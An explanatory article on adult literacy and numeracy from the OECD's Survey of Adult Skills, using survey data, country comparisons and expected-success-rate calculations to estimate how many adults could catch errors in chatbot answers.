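# Adult literacy and numeracy and the ability of users to check AI outputs

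## Checking an AI answer and measuring adult skills

Checking an AI output means finding out whether it is correct, by reading it critically, comparing it with a source or redoing a calculation. Chatbots and other generative AI systems, which produce text, figures and images on request, write fluently but sometimes get things wrong. The companies that sell these systems, lawmakers and employers often rely on a person to notice the errors. Researchers call it over-reliance when the person accepts a wrong output. How many people could notice such errors depends partly on how well adults read and work with numbers. The main international evidence on these skills comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The survey is also called PIAAC, after the Programme for the International Assessment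 of Adult Competencies.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a woman gets a two-page notice about her housing benefit and asks a chatbot to summarise it. The notice requires her to report her new job within 14 days and send in a payslip, but the summary presents these as alternatives. The notice also lists her old and new monthly payments, 400 and 340 euros. The chatbot describes this as a 12% cut, but the correct figure is 15%.

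To catch both errors, she must first understand the summary well enough to see that it offers her a choice. Then she has to suspect it, though the wording gives her no reason to, since 12% is as believable as 15%. Next she needs the source, which is easy to find here because the notice is on her table, though the sentence about payslips may be halfway down the second page. With a question about medicine or tax law, she would have to search for a source and decide whether to trust it. Finally, she must compare the two texts and notice that an "and" has become an "or".

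She also has to calculate the percentage, because the notice gives only the amounts. The difference is 60 euros, which is 15% of 400. If she divides by the new payment instead of the old one, she gets about 18%, so a person can redo the calculation and still get it wrong. Last, she has to decide whether to ignore the error, ask the chatbot again or ring the benefits office. A percentage that is three points off doesn't change what she is required to do, but she could lose the benefit over a missing payslip.

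A failure at any one step lets an error through. If she had an 80% chance of managing each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, she would get through all of them about 26% of the time. The 80% is invented, and real steps are not independent. A good reader will tend to do well at several of them, which raises the chance of completing all six. The steps also draw on different skills, since understanding, finding and comparing are mostly reading, while working out the percentage is arithmetic. Suspicion depends more on habit, time and what is at stake, and a skills test does little to measure it.

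### Correctness, authorship and AI literacy

Judging whether a text is correct is a different skill from telling whether a machine wrote it, though people often confuse the two. Much machine-written text is correct, and people make mistakes too. The woman with the benefit notice knows that a chatbot wrote her summary, but this does not help her find the sentence that is wrong. Someone who cannot recognize machine-written prose can still find the false figure by checking the summary against the notice.

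Knowing how AI works is different from having reading and number skills. The OECD published a framework for teaching AI literacy in schools on 18 June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* (2026), the framework defines AI literacy as a mix of knowledge, skills and attitudes with which learners can understand how AI systems function, evaluate their outputs critically and use them responsibly. Because this definition includes evaluating outputs, AI literacy seems to overlap with checking more than it does. A lesson on how chatbots invent facts may well make the woman more suspicious, which is one of the steps in checking, but it will not teach her to work out a percentage. From here on, AI literacy means knowledge of how AI systems work and fail and how to use them, and does not include reading and number skills.

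### Who takes the survey and what it tests

The latest round, in 2022–23, measured the skills of about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, says they represent 673 million people.

The US National Center for Education Statistics describes the survey procedure in *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*. Each country draws a random sample of residents, whatever their citizenship or language, from a list that must cover at least 95% of the target population. The sample leaves out people in prisons, hospitals, nursing homes and military barracks. An interviewer first goes through a questionnaire on education, work and background. The respondent then works alone on a tablet, starting with eight literacy and eight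 numeracy questions that sort people into easier or harder versions of the test. In the United States 4,574 people completed the assessment, including some aged 66 to 74, and each received $100. The number of people was below the US target because participation was low.

The survey is especially useful here because it samples adults at random. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that comparisons between AI and people usually rely on whichever humans are easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. Such a study can show that some people catch an error, but it gives a poor estimate of how many adults would.

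The survey defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating, and reflecting on written texts" in order to reach one's goals, develop one's knowledge and potential, and take part in society. It defines numeracy as "accessing, using, and reasoning critically with mathematical content, information and ideas" in the situations of adult life. Both definitions appear in the OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies*. A third part of the test measures adaptive problem solving, the ability to solve problems in situations that change while a person is working on them.

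Evaluating is the part of literacy closest to checking an AI answer. The NCES's *What PIAAC Measures* explains that evaluating includes judging the accuracy and reliability of both a text's content and its source. Only 15 of the 80 literacy questions test evaluating and reflecting, while 30 test accessing information and 35 test understanding it. A literacy score therefore mainly measures how well people find and understand information in texts. Checking an answer requires those skills too, so the score is still informative, but it does not specifically measure how well people catch errors.

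Test-takers also don't have to suspect a mistake on their own. In one released numeracy question, they are told that someone has typed a wrong value into an online calculator, and they have to find it. People reading an AI answer at home aren't told whether it contains a mistake.

The survey measures proficiency in the language of the test, usually an official language of the country. The OECD gave residents who could not communicate with the interviewer a short questionnaire on such things as age and years of schooling, then estimated their scores with a statistical model. Some of these residents would probably do much better in another language. A chatbot can write in that language, so a recent immigrant might easily read its summary of a benefit notice but be unable to compare the summary with the notice.

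### Scores, levels and the 67% rule

The survey places people and questions on the same 500-point scale. A person's score marks the difficulty at which that person has a 67% chance of answering correctly. Someone who scores 300 in literacy will thus get a question of difficulty 300 right about two times in three. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* works out the same person's chances on other questions:

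| Difficulty of the question | Chance of success for a person scoring 300 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 97% |
| 250 | 95% |
| 300 | 67% |
| 350 | 28% |

A person who is likely to succeed at a task will probably fail one that is 50 points harder and almost certainly succeed at one that is 50 points easier.

For ease of reporting, the OECD cuts the scale into proficiency levels, with the same cut-off scores for literacy and numeracy.

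| Level | Score | Typical reading tasks | Typical number tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Single sentences and very short, simple paragraphs | One-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 176–225 | One page with little distracting information and an obvious match to the question | One or two steps with simple decimals, fractions and percentages |
| 2 | 226–275 | Longer texts with some distracting information; simple inferences | Several steps; evaluating simple claims |
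| 3 | 276–325 | Dense or long texts, sometimes from sources that conflict; judging relevance or credibility | Several conditions or data sources at once |
| 4 | 326–375 | Long, dense texts over several pages; subtle claims about evidence | Multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
| 5 | 376 and over | No direct information, because the test has no reading tasks this hard | Judging whether a data set supports a claim |

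An adult at or below Level 1 in literacy or in numeracy has what the OECD calls low foundational skills.

A person at the very bottom of Level 3 gets only about half of the Level 3 questions right, and according to NCES, someone at the top of a level gets about 80% of that level's questions right. People at Level 2 will answer some Level 3 questions correctly, and people at Level 4 will miss a few. An estimate of how many adults would succeed at a task therefore has to average everyone's chances, because counting the people above a cutoff gives the wrong answer. NCES states that the assessment was not meant to identify a minimum level for full participation in society, and the same caution applies to a minimum for using AI.

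Literacy and numeracy scores are not directly comparable, although both scales run to 500. A person who scores 280 in literacy and 260 in numeracy is not necessarily better at reading than at working with numbers. The two skills can be compared only by looking at the person's rank among other adults on each scale.

### How adult literacy research came to AI

The argument linking these skills to AI came from adult education. In *Writing with artificial intelligence?*, Grotlüschen and colleagues (2024) discussed International Literacy Day in September 2023, the first since the launch of ChatGPT. They listed disinformation, biased algorithms and the collection of personal data among the main dangers of generative AI. They argued that controlling these dangers requires precise reading and high literacy, and that critical reading is what adults with low literacy find hardest.

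Slides by Grotlüschen (2023), in *Schreiben mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, give results for 186 respondents to a short online survey of people who had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool. About 84% said they took care not to fall for fake news, but only 46% said they checked the results each time. 42% said they had found invented information believable at first sight. Less practised users expected correct information more often than practised users did, and checked less often.

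These figures support only part of the argument. The invitation went out through LinkedIn, Twitter and newsletters for people in literacy work and adult education, so the respondents were probably better readers than most users. The survey had no reading test, and it left out questions on age and schooling because such questions make people quit. It points to a gap between being wary of AI answers and checking them. The claim that weak readers check less well is a reasonable inference from earlier literacy research, but the survey could not confirm it with these respondents.

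One Twitter user also objected to the question about checking. The user wrote that people can run a few lines of code to see whether they work, but have to either check an explanation of a metabolic process or believe it. How much people check would then depend on the task and the possible consequences, and a single percentage for "checks each time" doesn't show that variation.

### AI on the survey's own questions

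The OECD had already used the survey's questions to assess AI. In 2021 it asked 11 computer scientists to judge whether the AI of the time could answer each question correctly. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later added ratings for numeracy. The results are the majority opinions of these experts, as the OECD did not test any AI system on the questions.

The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports that experts expected AI to answer 80% of the literacy questions correctly, compared with 50% for the average adult and 67% for an adult at Level 3. A similar panel in 2016 had estimated 55% for AI. For numeracy, the experts' estimate was 66%, compared with 57% for the average adult, but this estimate is much less reliable because the experts disagreed. Five thought AI could answer few of the numeracy questions, five thought it could answer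 most, and a single vote often decided the result. Some had imagined a separate program for each question, while others had imagined one system for all of them. The full report, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The experts also forecast that AI would solve every question in both tests by 2026.

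All this is now out of date, as are the first direct tests on comparable questions. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The models scored higher than the average student in reading and science. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of the tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students solved 51%.

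Later models did much better. Romero and colleagues cite scores of 85–88% for leading models on a set of graduate-level science questions where specialists average about 70%. The adult survey uses different questions, so it is an inference, though a modest one, that these models would also do well on it. The OECD itself describes the survey's tasks as "now well within the reach of modern AI".

The OECD still sees value in testing adults on these questions because a person who answers a few dozen correctly has a general skill that will show in many other situations. A machine's success on the same questions is weaker evidence of what else it can do. This matters for checking because an AI's high test score does not guarantee that its next summary of a benefit notice will be correct.

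The OECD also expects workers to move from producing translations or code to verifying them, which it calls slightly simpler work. Verifying is sometimes simpler, since a wrong total is easy to spot once the right one is on the page. But whoever verifies a translation needs to know both languages, and the woman who asked for a summary because the notice was hard to read would still have to read the notice to check the summary.

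## How literacy and numeracy are spread among adults

Adults in the OECD countries that took part in the survey score an average of 260 in literacy and 263 in numeracy, both in the upper half of Level 2. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the share of 16-to-65-year-olds at each level, averaged over the countries. The last two columns below show running totals of these shares, from the lowest level up.

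| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Literacy, this level or lower | Numeracy, this level or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 26.0% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |

The average counts each country once, so Chile weighs as much as the United States.

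About a quarter of adults are at the two lowest levels. They can read a single page at most and need a question that points clearly to the answer. Almost a third are at Level 2 and can also work through a simple website, keep more than one condition in mind and read a stacked bar chart. Only about 12% reach Level 4 or 5 in literacy. They can understand long texts on unfamiliar subjects, including conditions that change what a sentence means for them.

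About 43% of adults score at Level 3 or higher in reading, the first level at which the OECD's description includes comparing the credibility of different pieces of information. Evaluating simple claims about numbers first appears in the description of Level 2 numeracy, but neither level marks the point at which someone can check an AI answer.

### Low skills by country

Across the OECD countries, 31% of adults have low foundational skills, meaning they are weak in literacy, numeracy or both, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of a 2026 report. This is higher than the share with low literacy (26%) or low numeracy (25%) because some people are weak in only one. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) reports that about two in three adults with low foundational skills are weak in both, or roughly a fifth of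 all adults.

The share runs from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile. These are some of the countries in between, with their average scores:

| Country | Low foundational skills | Average literacy score | Average numeracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13% | 289 | 291 |
| Finland | 15% | 296 | 294 |
| England | 24% | 272 | 268 |
| Germany | 26% | 266 | 273 |
| OECD average | 31% | 260 | 263 |
| France | 33% | 255 | 257 |
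| United States | 37% | 258 | 249 |
| Italy | 42% | 245 | 244 |
| Chile | 61% | 218 | 214 |

Americans read about as well as the OECD average, but the United States has more adults with low skills than most countries. This is partly because its average numeracy score is 14 points below the OECD average, and partly because its scores vary widely. In literacy, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is more than 160 points in the United States, compared with 140 points in the average country. A company that tests its chatbot on well-educated Americans will therefore learn little about how a large part of the country would cope with its answers.

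Countries also differ in which skill is weaker. In England, Canada and the United States, low numeracy is more common than low literacy. In Austria, Latvia and Singapore, more than a quarter of the adults with low skills have low literacy but not low numeracy. The OECD thinks language may explain this better than a general difficulty with learning.

Most adults with low skills can understand basic sentences, but according to the OECD they lack fluency, so reading takes effort. This probably matters a good deal for checking an AI answer, which requires reading the answer, then the source, and then parts of both again. A person who finds one reading tiring has a good reason to stop after the first.

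### Differences by age, schooling and background

Schooling makes the largest difference. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* reports that 54% of adults who did not finish upper secondary school have low foundational skills, compared with 16% of those with a university or other tertiary qualification. Because about one in six graduates has low skills, an employer can't assume that a reviewer with a degree reads and calculates well.

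Graduates' skills also vary by country. Finns who stopped after upper secondary school average 288 in literacy, which is higher than the average for graduates in 19 of the 31 countries and economies. Graduates in Chile average 249. In numeracy, graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics average 304, while other graduates average 285.

The OECD also tested how well such facts identify people with low skills. Given one adult with low skills and one without, a statistical model based only on education picks out the one with low skills about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding jobs, parents' education and other facts raises this to 78%. Many surveys of AI users ask about education but don't test reading, so they can give only a rough idea of users' skills.

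Low skills are also more common among older adults, affecting 43% of those aged 55 to 65 compared with about 24% of the youngest adults. This is partly because older people went to school in a different period and often for fewer years. But skills also decline with age. The OECD compared people born in the same years at both rounds of the survey and found that older adults had lost more than 20 points in literacy in nearly half of the countries.

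About 52% of people born abroad have low skills, compared with 27% of people born in the country. Much of this gap comes from language and schooling. After the OECD adjusts for these and other background factors, the gap is no longer statistically significant in the United States, Ireland and several other countries. It remains at 20 percentage points in France and 30 in Korea.

Adults with at least one tertiary-educated parent score 50 points higher in literacy, a full proficiency level, than adults whose parents did not finish upper secondary school. Part of this advantage comes through their own schooling. But among adults with similar schooling and backgrounds, those with low-educated parents are still more likely to have low skills, by 5 percentage points in Spain and 27 in Israel.

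Men and women are equally likely to have low skills. Women average 3 points more in literacy and men 10 points more in numeracy.

### Change since the first round

Twenty-seven countries and economies also took part in the survey's first round, most of them in 2011–12. Since then, the share of adults with low foundational skills has risen in 11 of them, including the United States and Korea, and has fallen only in Denmark and Finland. In the rest, any change was too small to distinguish from chance.

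Average scores have changed slightly more favourably in numeracy than in literacy. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy rose in 2 countries, fell in 11 and stayed about the same in 14. Numeracy rose in 8, fell in 7 and stayed about the same in 12. Most of the decline in literacy came from the weakest readers. In 17 countries the gap between the best and worst tenths of readers grew, sometimes while the average hardly changed.

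Populations also aged and took in more migrants over the decade, and older adults and migrants tend to score lower. To see how much this mattered, the OECD reweighted the second-round sample so that its mix of ages, sexes and migration backgrounds matched the first. If people over 55 had become more numerous, for example, each of them would count for a little less. The weights do not adjust for education levels, which rose over the same years and should have pushed scores up.

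With the new weights, the share of adults with low skills falls significantly in seven countries (Canada, Chile, Denmark, England, Finland, Norway and Sweden), compared with two without them. In Austria, the share rises by about six percentage points instead of about ten. The adjustment changes almost nothing in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, so people there now do worse than people of the same age and background did earlier.

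The adjusted figures are a better guide to whether schools and adult education are improving. The unadjusted figures are more useful for estimating how many people can check an AI answer today, because the population now using these systems is older and includes more recent migrants.

The trend is somewhat uncertain because the test changed between rounds. About a quarter of people took the first round on paper, but the OECD has since moved the whole test to tablets. It also added more questions on digital texts and changed how it scores the weakest readers. Many questions appeared in both rounds, which links the two scales, and the OECD allows for the remaining uncertainty when it decides whether a change is significant. Large national shifts are therefore fairly safe to believe, but not small shifts within small groups.

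### How well the figures describe the population

About 3 of the 31 percentage points represent people who never answered a test question. They are the residents with a language barrier, whose scores the OECD estimated, and others who completed the main questionnaire but did not take the test.

The effect is much larger in some countries. In Denmark, people with a language barrier account for 5.2 points of the 20%. Across all countries, 91% of people with such a barrier were born abroad and 31% have a qualification beyond secondary school. So for many of them, a low score reflects the language of the test more than a lack of schooling.

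The OECD attached a warning to Poland's results. Poland's average literacy score fell by 31 points, the largest drop of any country, and the share of adults at or below Level 1 rose from 19% to 39%. The OECD's *Reader's guide* explains that nine Polish interviewers had suspiciously many respondents who rushed or skipped questions. Some of these interviewers had reported an implausible number of interviews in a day, and one had made up seven. The OECD threw out the test answers from 559 cases and estimated those scores from the questionnaire.

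Part of the problem remained. *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?* (Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś, 2026), by two researchers at Poland's Educational Research Institute, compared interviewers who worked in the same places. Scores should have differed little between these interviewers, but the interviewer accounted for 15–18% of the variation. The share of literacy questions left unanswered had risen from 5.6% to 14.2% since the first round, while the share of wrong answers had barely changed. Many people seem to have given up or hurried. Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś could not determine how much of the decline this explains, and they still regard the decline as real.

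The OECD found similar clusters around certain interviewers in Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, Slovakia and Spain. This matters for the trend because Poland, Lithuania and New Zealand had three of the four largest falls in literacy. Korea, which had the other, is not on the list. Skipping questions makes people look less skilled than they are, but it may be closer to what they do with AI answers in everyday life, when nobody is encouraging them.

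Other features of the survey probably make adults look better at checking than they are. In most countries it leaves out people over 65, and scores are lowest among those aged 55 to 65 almost everywhere. According to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, most countries that draw their sample from a population register also miss undocumented immigrants. The test has no time limit, and the interviewer sits nearby and urges people to keep going, whereas few people read a chatbot's answer under such conditions.

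Some literacy researchers object to the survey for a different reason. They see reading as something people do together and for a purpose, and doubt that a test taken alone can capture it. Perry, Shaw and Saberimoghaddam (2020), in *Literacy practices and the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies*, examined the accompanying questionnaire, which records how often people read certain kinds of text. They concluded that it leaves out the context, the purpose and the other people involved.

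The objection is partly right here. A man who would fail the test question about a tenancy agreement may still handle his own agreement well, because he knows the flat and can ask his sister. There is also some evidence that practice matters. *Adults' Engagement in Reading, Writing and Numeracy Practices* reports that how much people read and write predicts most social and economic outcomes about as strongly as their test scores do. But people can also ask a chatbot about subjects they have no experience of and can't ask anyone they know about. They then have to rely mostly on the skills the test measures.

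### The claim that most Americans read below a sixth-grade level

Articles about AI and literacy often state that 54% of American adults, or 130 million people, read below a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12). The Survey of Adult Skills is the source of the 54% figure but not of the comparison to a school grade.

*Assessing the Economic Gains of Eradicating Illiteracy* (Rothwell, 2020), a study by the polling company Gallup, used US results from 2012 to 2017, in which 54% of Americans aged 16 to 74 scored below Level 3 in literacy. Rothwell called all of them "at least partially illiterate", a strong phrase for a group that includes everyone at Level 2. He also wrote that people at Level 2 can evaluate product reviews. The study does not mention school grades.

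The grade seems to have come from the charity that sponsored the study, the Barbara Bush Foundation. In its press release, *New Study Finds the U.S. Could Be Losing $2.2 Trillion Annually* (2020), the foundation described Level 3 as "a sixth grade level" and Level 2 as "a third to fifth grade level". It acknowledges in the notes to its online map that the grades are estimates, because the survey's levels do not correspond to school grades.

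The claim then gained authority as others repeated it. APM Research Lab, a US public-media research group, published it in Schmidt's article *Reading the numbers* (2022). A few months later, a Snopes fact-check, *Do More Than Half of Americans Read Below 6th-Grade Level?* (2022), cited that article and rated the claim true. In November 2024, a social media post with the figure reached nearly four million views. The post's source was the "National Literacy Institute", which KSDK's *Recent claims about American literacy statistics are misleading* identified as a private company in Houston that sells workshops. APM Research Lab deleted the claim from the article on 17 November 2024 and noted that the survey's organisers discourage comparisons with school grades.

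There is good reason to discourage comparisons between the survey's levels and school grades. *Are most Americans illiterate?* (Haspel and Greco, 2026) explains that the survey tests whether adults can use practical texts. One question shows a letter from a preschool and asks for the latest time parents may drop off a child. A school reading test covers other things, and nobody has given the survey's test to sixth-graders to match its levels to grades.

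Even the 54% depends on a choice of cutoff. A post to a mailing list of reading researchers, *$2.2 trillion gain if overcome adult illiteracy*, compared Gallup's figure with an older, greatly exaggerated count of Americans with poor literacy. The post attributed the exaggeration to the "response probability", the chance of success a person needs on a task before the test counts it as within reach. The current survey sets it at 67%. Raising it to 80% would move many people down a level without any change in how they read.

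The claim reappeared anyway. Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce* (8 June 2026) states that roughly 130 million adults read below a sixth-grade level and gives "adult literacy estimates" as its source. National University's *49 Adult Literacy Statistics and Facts for 2026* repeats the claim alongside the survey's actual results. Axios also credits the charity ProLiteracy with a count of 43 million adults below a third-grade level, but ProLiteracy's *Facts & Research* page now lists 59 million at the lowest level of literacy.

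The article's main argument is that AI lets workers finish tasks they may not understand, which hides weak reading until somebody has to judge an answer. This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the sixth-grade figure. Workers with poor literacy have long relied on family and colleagues, as one specialist told Axios, and a chatbot is easier to ask. But the article is based on interviews with people who work in adult education or study it, and it includes no measurements of how such workers deal with AI answers.

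According to NCES, 28% of American adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017, and another 29% scored at Level 2. About 57% were therefore below Level 3, almost exactly the OECD average. Level 3 is unlikely to mark a sixth-grade reading level, because most adults in rich countries would then read below that level, including many who manage contracts, manuals and newspapers every day.

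### Adults outside the survey

The 31 countries and economies are mostly rich, but many AI users live in countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, which have taken part in neither round. For most of the world, the only available figure is the literacy rate, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, defines as the percentage of an age group that can read and write. By that measure, more than 700 million adults worldwide are illiterate.

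A literacy rate doesn't help much in judging who could check a text, because it divides people into only two groups, and the literate group includes everyone from a slow reader of single sentences to a lawyer. Countries also collect it differently. UNESCO, quoted by Snopes, warns that some countries count everyone without schooling as illiterate and others rely on self-reports. One website gave the United States a rate of 86% and ranked it 125th in the world, just behind Oman, but on the OECD's test, American adults read about as well as those in Czechia and New Zealand.

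Some poorer countries have direct tests of adults' reading. Mexico, Peru and Ecuador took part late in the survey's first round, and adults there scored below Level 3 on average, however many years of schooling they had. The World Bank's STEP surveys, which began in the early 2010s, tested adults in low- and middle-income countries including Ghana, Kenya, Bolivia and Vietnam, using reading questions linked to the OECD's scale. They covered mainly cities, where people tend to have more schooling, and they had no comparable test of numeracy.

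These results are old, and they describe whole populations rather than the people who use AI. In a country where many adults lack a good internet connection, AI users are probably younger, more urban and better educated than average, so their skills could be well above the national figure. But many of them use chatbots in English or another language they learned at school, and no international survey has measured how well they read that language.

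## Estimating how many people could check an AI answer

The OECD designed its current test before ChatGPT came out, so nobody taking it had to check an AI answer. But some of its questions require much the same work, such as deciding which claims a text supports. The OECD has published how difficult these questions are and how likely people with different scores are to answer questions at each difficulty level correctly. These figures, together with the share of adults at each proficiency level, can be used to roughly estimate how many people would get a similar check right.

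### Test questions that resemble a check

The first three columns below summarise OECD descriptions. The last column names the check of an AI answer that seems closest to each question.

| Question | Difficulty | What people have to do | Similar check of an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Comparison | Literacy, 230 (Level 2) | Choose what would make an online review of an app more credible | Judging whether an answer gives good reasons to believe it |
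| Recycling Guide | Literacy, 270 (Level 2) | Find out on a six-page website how to order a recycling cart | Finding the passage that an answer relies on |
| Online Learning | Literacy, 325 (Level 3) | Pick the advertised advantages of online courses that an employee's account supports | Deciding which claims in a summary the source supports |
| Desk Cycling | Literacy, 362 (Level 4) | Find a statement on which a blogger and a study director quoted in an article would agree | Checking an answer that combines two sources |
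| Zoo Visitors | Numeracy, 280 (Level 3) | Decide from a table of visitor numbers when extra staff would do most to shorten the queues | Checking a recommendation against a table |
| Electric Cars | Numeracy, 348 (Level 4) | Work out from two charts how long an electric car takes to make up for its higher price | Redoing a calculation with several steps |

The Online Learning task comes closest to checking an AI summary against its source. People read a factory employee's account of an online course his company provided and an advertisement that lists several advantages of such courses, then pick the advantages that the employee's experience supports. Someone checking an AI summary does the same thing when they decide which of its claims the original document supports.

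According to the OECD, Online Learning is the hardest Level 3 question because nothing in the employee's account directly matches the wording of the advertisement. Readers have to work out what his remarks imply and then compare the two texts. AI summaries also rephrase their sources, so a reader who only looks for matching words will have trouble checking them too.

App Comparison is much easier, and is the easiest question in the test that requires evaluating a text. People choose which of four options would make a review more credible. This skill is useful with product reviews, but an AI answer can name a source and give exact figures and still be wrong. A person could therefore do well on App Comparison and miss most errors in AI answers.

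How hard a check is depends on the document. In *Literacy Skills at and Around Level 2 of the PIAAC Cycle 2*, a paper for the US testing organisation ETS, Rouet, Britt and Richter (2025) trace the rising difficulty of the literacy questions to the text, the task and the fit between the two. A text is harder if it is long, unfamiliar or one of several. A task is harder if it requires several pieces of information, and the fit is poor if the text doesn't state the answer outright or contains a lot of distracting information.

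By these criteria, the summary of the housing benefit notice is probably easier to check than Online Learning, because the notice has only two pages and the summary will repeat many of its words. Checking the percentage also takes fewer steps than Electric Cars, where people have to combine purchase prices, costs per kilometre and yearly mileage, then convert the result into years and months. A summary of a 20-page insurance policy would be much harder to check.

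### Counting the adults above a level

The simplest estimate is the share of adults who score at or above the level of the task. On average across OECD countries, 42.6% of adults score at Level 3 or higher in literacy, and 11.7% at Level 4 or higher. The shares for numeracy are 44.5% and 13.9%. By this count, about four in ten adults could manage a task like Online Learning, and about one in nine could manage one like Desk Cycling.

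Such a cut-off counts a person who scores 277 as able to do Level 3 tasks and a person who scores 275 as unable, although they are almost equally likely to get those tasks right.

### The expected success rate

A better estimate is the expected success rate, the share of a population that would be likely to do a task correctly. To calculate it, one multiplies the share of adults at each level by their chance of success and adds up the results:

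expected success rate = sum over all levels of (share of adults at the level × their chance of success)

The OECD gives the average chance of success on questions of each level for people with scores from 150 to 425. The table below uses the chance for a person whose score is in the middle of each level. The group below Level 1 has no useful midpoint, so the table uses 150, the lowest score for which the OECD gives a figure.

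| Literacy level | Score used | Share of adults | Chance on a Level 2 task | Chance on a Level 3 task | Chance on a Level 4 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 150 | 8.9% | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 200 | 17.1% | 45% | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | 250 | 31.4% | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| 3 | 300 | 30.9% | 83% | 66% | 26% |
| 4 | 350 | 10.6% | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| 5 | 400 | 1.1% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| **Expected success rate** | | | **67%** | **47%** | **18%** |

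For a Level 3 task, for example, adults below Level 1 contribute 8.9% × 0.07, or 0.6 percentage points. The full sum is 0.6 + 3.2 + 12.6 + 20.4 + 9.0 + 1.0, or about 47%.

The same calculation for numeracy gives similar results for the easier tasks and a higher one for Level 4 tasks:

| Numeracy level | Score used | Share of adults | Chance on a Level 2 task | Chance on a Level 3 task | Chance on a Level 4 task |
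|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 150 | 8.6% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 16.3% | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 250 | 30.6% | 68% | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 300 | 30.6% | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| 4 | 350 | 12.2% | 99% | 85% | 66% |
| 5 | 400 | 1.7% | 100% | 94% | 84% |
| **Expected success rate** | | | **68%** | **49%** | **32%** |

For Level 3 reading tasks, the expected success rate (47%) is close to the share of adults above the cut-off (43%), but mostly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel out. About 12% of all adults are at Level 3 or higher and would still get such a task wrong, while about 16% are below Level 3 and would get it right. The errors don't cancel out at Level 4, where the cut-off gives 12% for reading and 14% for numeracy, but the expected success rates are 18% and 32%.

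The difference is large for numeracy because lower scorers are more likely to answer hard numeracy questions correctly than hard literacy questions. Someone who scores 250 gets 23% of the Level 4 numeracy questions right but only 7% of the Level 4 literacy questions. This may be due more to the questions in the test than to any general ability to solve hard numeracy problems.

### How precise the estimates are

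The OECD's figures differ slightly within the same chapter. According to the text, a person who scores 300 in literacy has a 90% chance of answering Level 2 questions correctly, 68% for Level 3 and 29% for Level 4, but the table gives 83%, 66% and 26%. Using the figures from the text for everyone at Level 3 would raise the expected success rates by about two percentage points for Level 2 tasks and by one point or less for the others.

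Using midpoints also makes little difference to the results. They change by less than a point if literacy scores are instead assumed to follow a bell curve with the average of 260 and standard deviation of 55 that the OECD reports. The figures for the weakest scorers are less reliable. In numeracy, people who score 150 appear to do better on Level 3 questions than on Level 2 questions, which is very unlikely to be true in general and may come from guessing. But this group is small and contributes less than one point to each of the numeracy results.

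It matters more that questions within a level differ in difficulty. The 47% applies to a typical Level 3 reading task, with a difficulty of around 300, but Online Learning has a difficulty of 325. Making a question 25 points harder affects a person's chance of success roughly as much as lowering their score by 25 points. Adjusting for this gives an expected success rate of 37%. Another rough method is to take the midpoint of the results for Levels 3 and 4, because Online Learning lies on the border between them, and this gives 32%. So about a third of adults would probably get Online Learning right.

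The 47% is an expected success rate, not the share of adults who can check AI answers. Most people would get some checks right. Someone with a literacy score of 250 would get about 40% of Level 3 checks right, and someone with a score of 350 would get 85% right. If each check is independent of the others, the person who scores 350 has a 44% chance of getting five in a row right. An employee who checks AI summaries all day will therefore miss some errors, even if he reads better than about nine in ten adults.

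Many AI answers contain both text and figures. Suppose a person has to do one Level 3 reading task and one Level 3 number task to check an answer. 23% of adults would get both right if reading and number skills were unrelated, and 28% would if everyone were at the same level in both. Good readers tend to be good with numbers, so the true figure is probably between the two, at about a quarter of adults.

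### Differences between countries

The calculation can be repeated for single countries with the shares in the OECD's *Percentage of adults who performed at each proficiency level in literacy*. These are the expected success rates on reading tasks:

| Country | Level 2 task | Level 3 task | Level 4 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 78% | 62% | 34% |
| Japan | 77% | 59% | 28% |
| England | 71% | 52% | 21% |
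| United States | 67% | 47% | 19% |
| Chile | 53% | 30% | 8% |

Finns would be about twice as likely as Chileans to do a Level 3 task correctly and four times as likely for a Level 4 task. The same chatbot errors would mislead a larger share of people in Chile than in Finland if they had to rely on their own reading. But even in Finland, which has the best readers in the survey, almost four in ten adults would fail a typical Level 3 task.

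### Who uses AI

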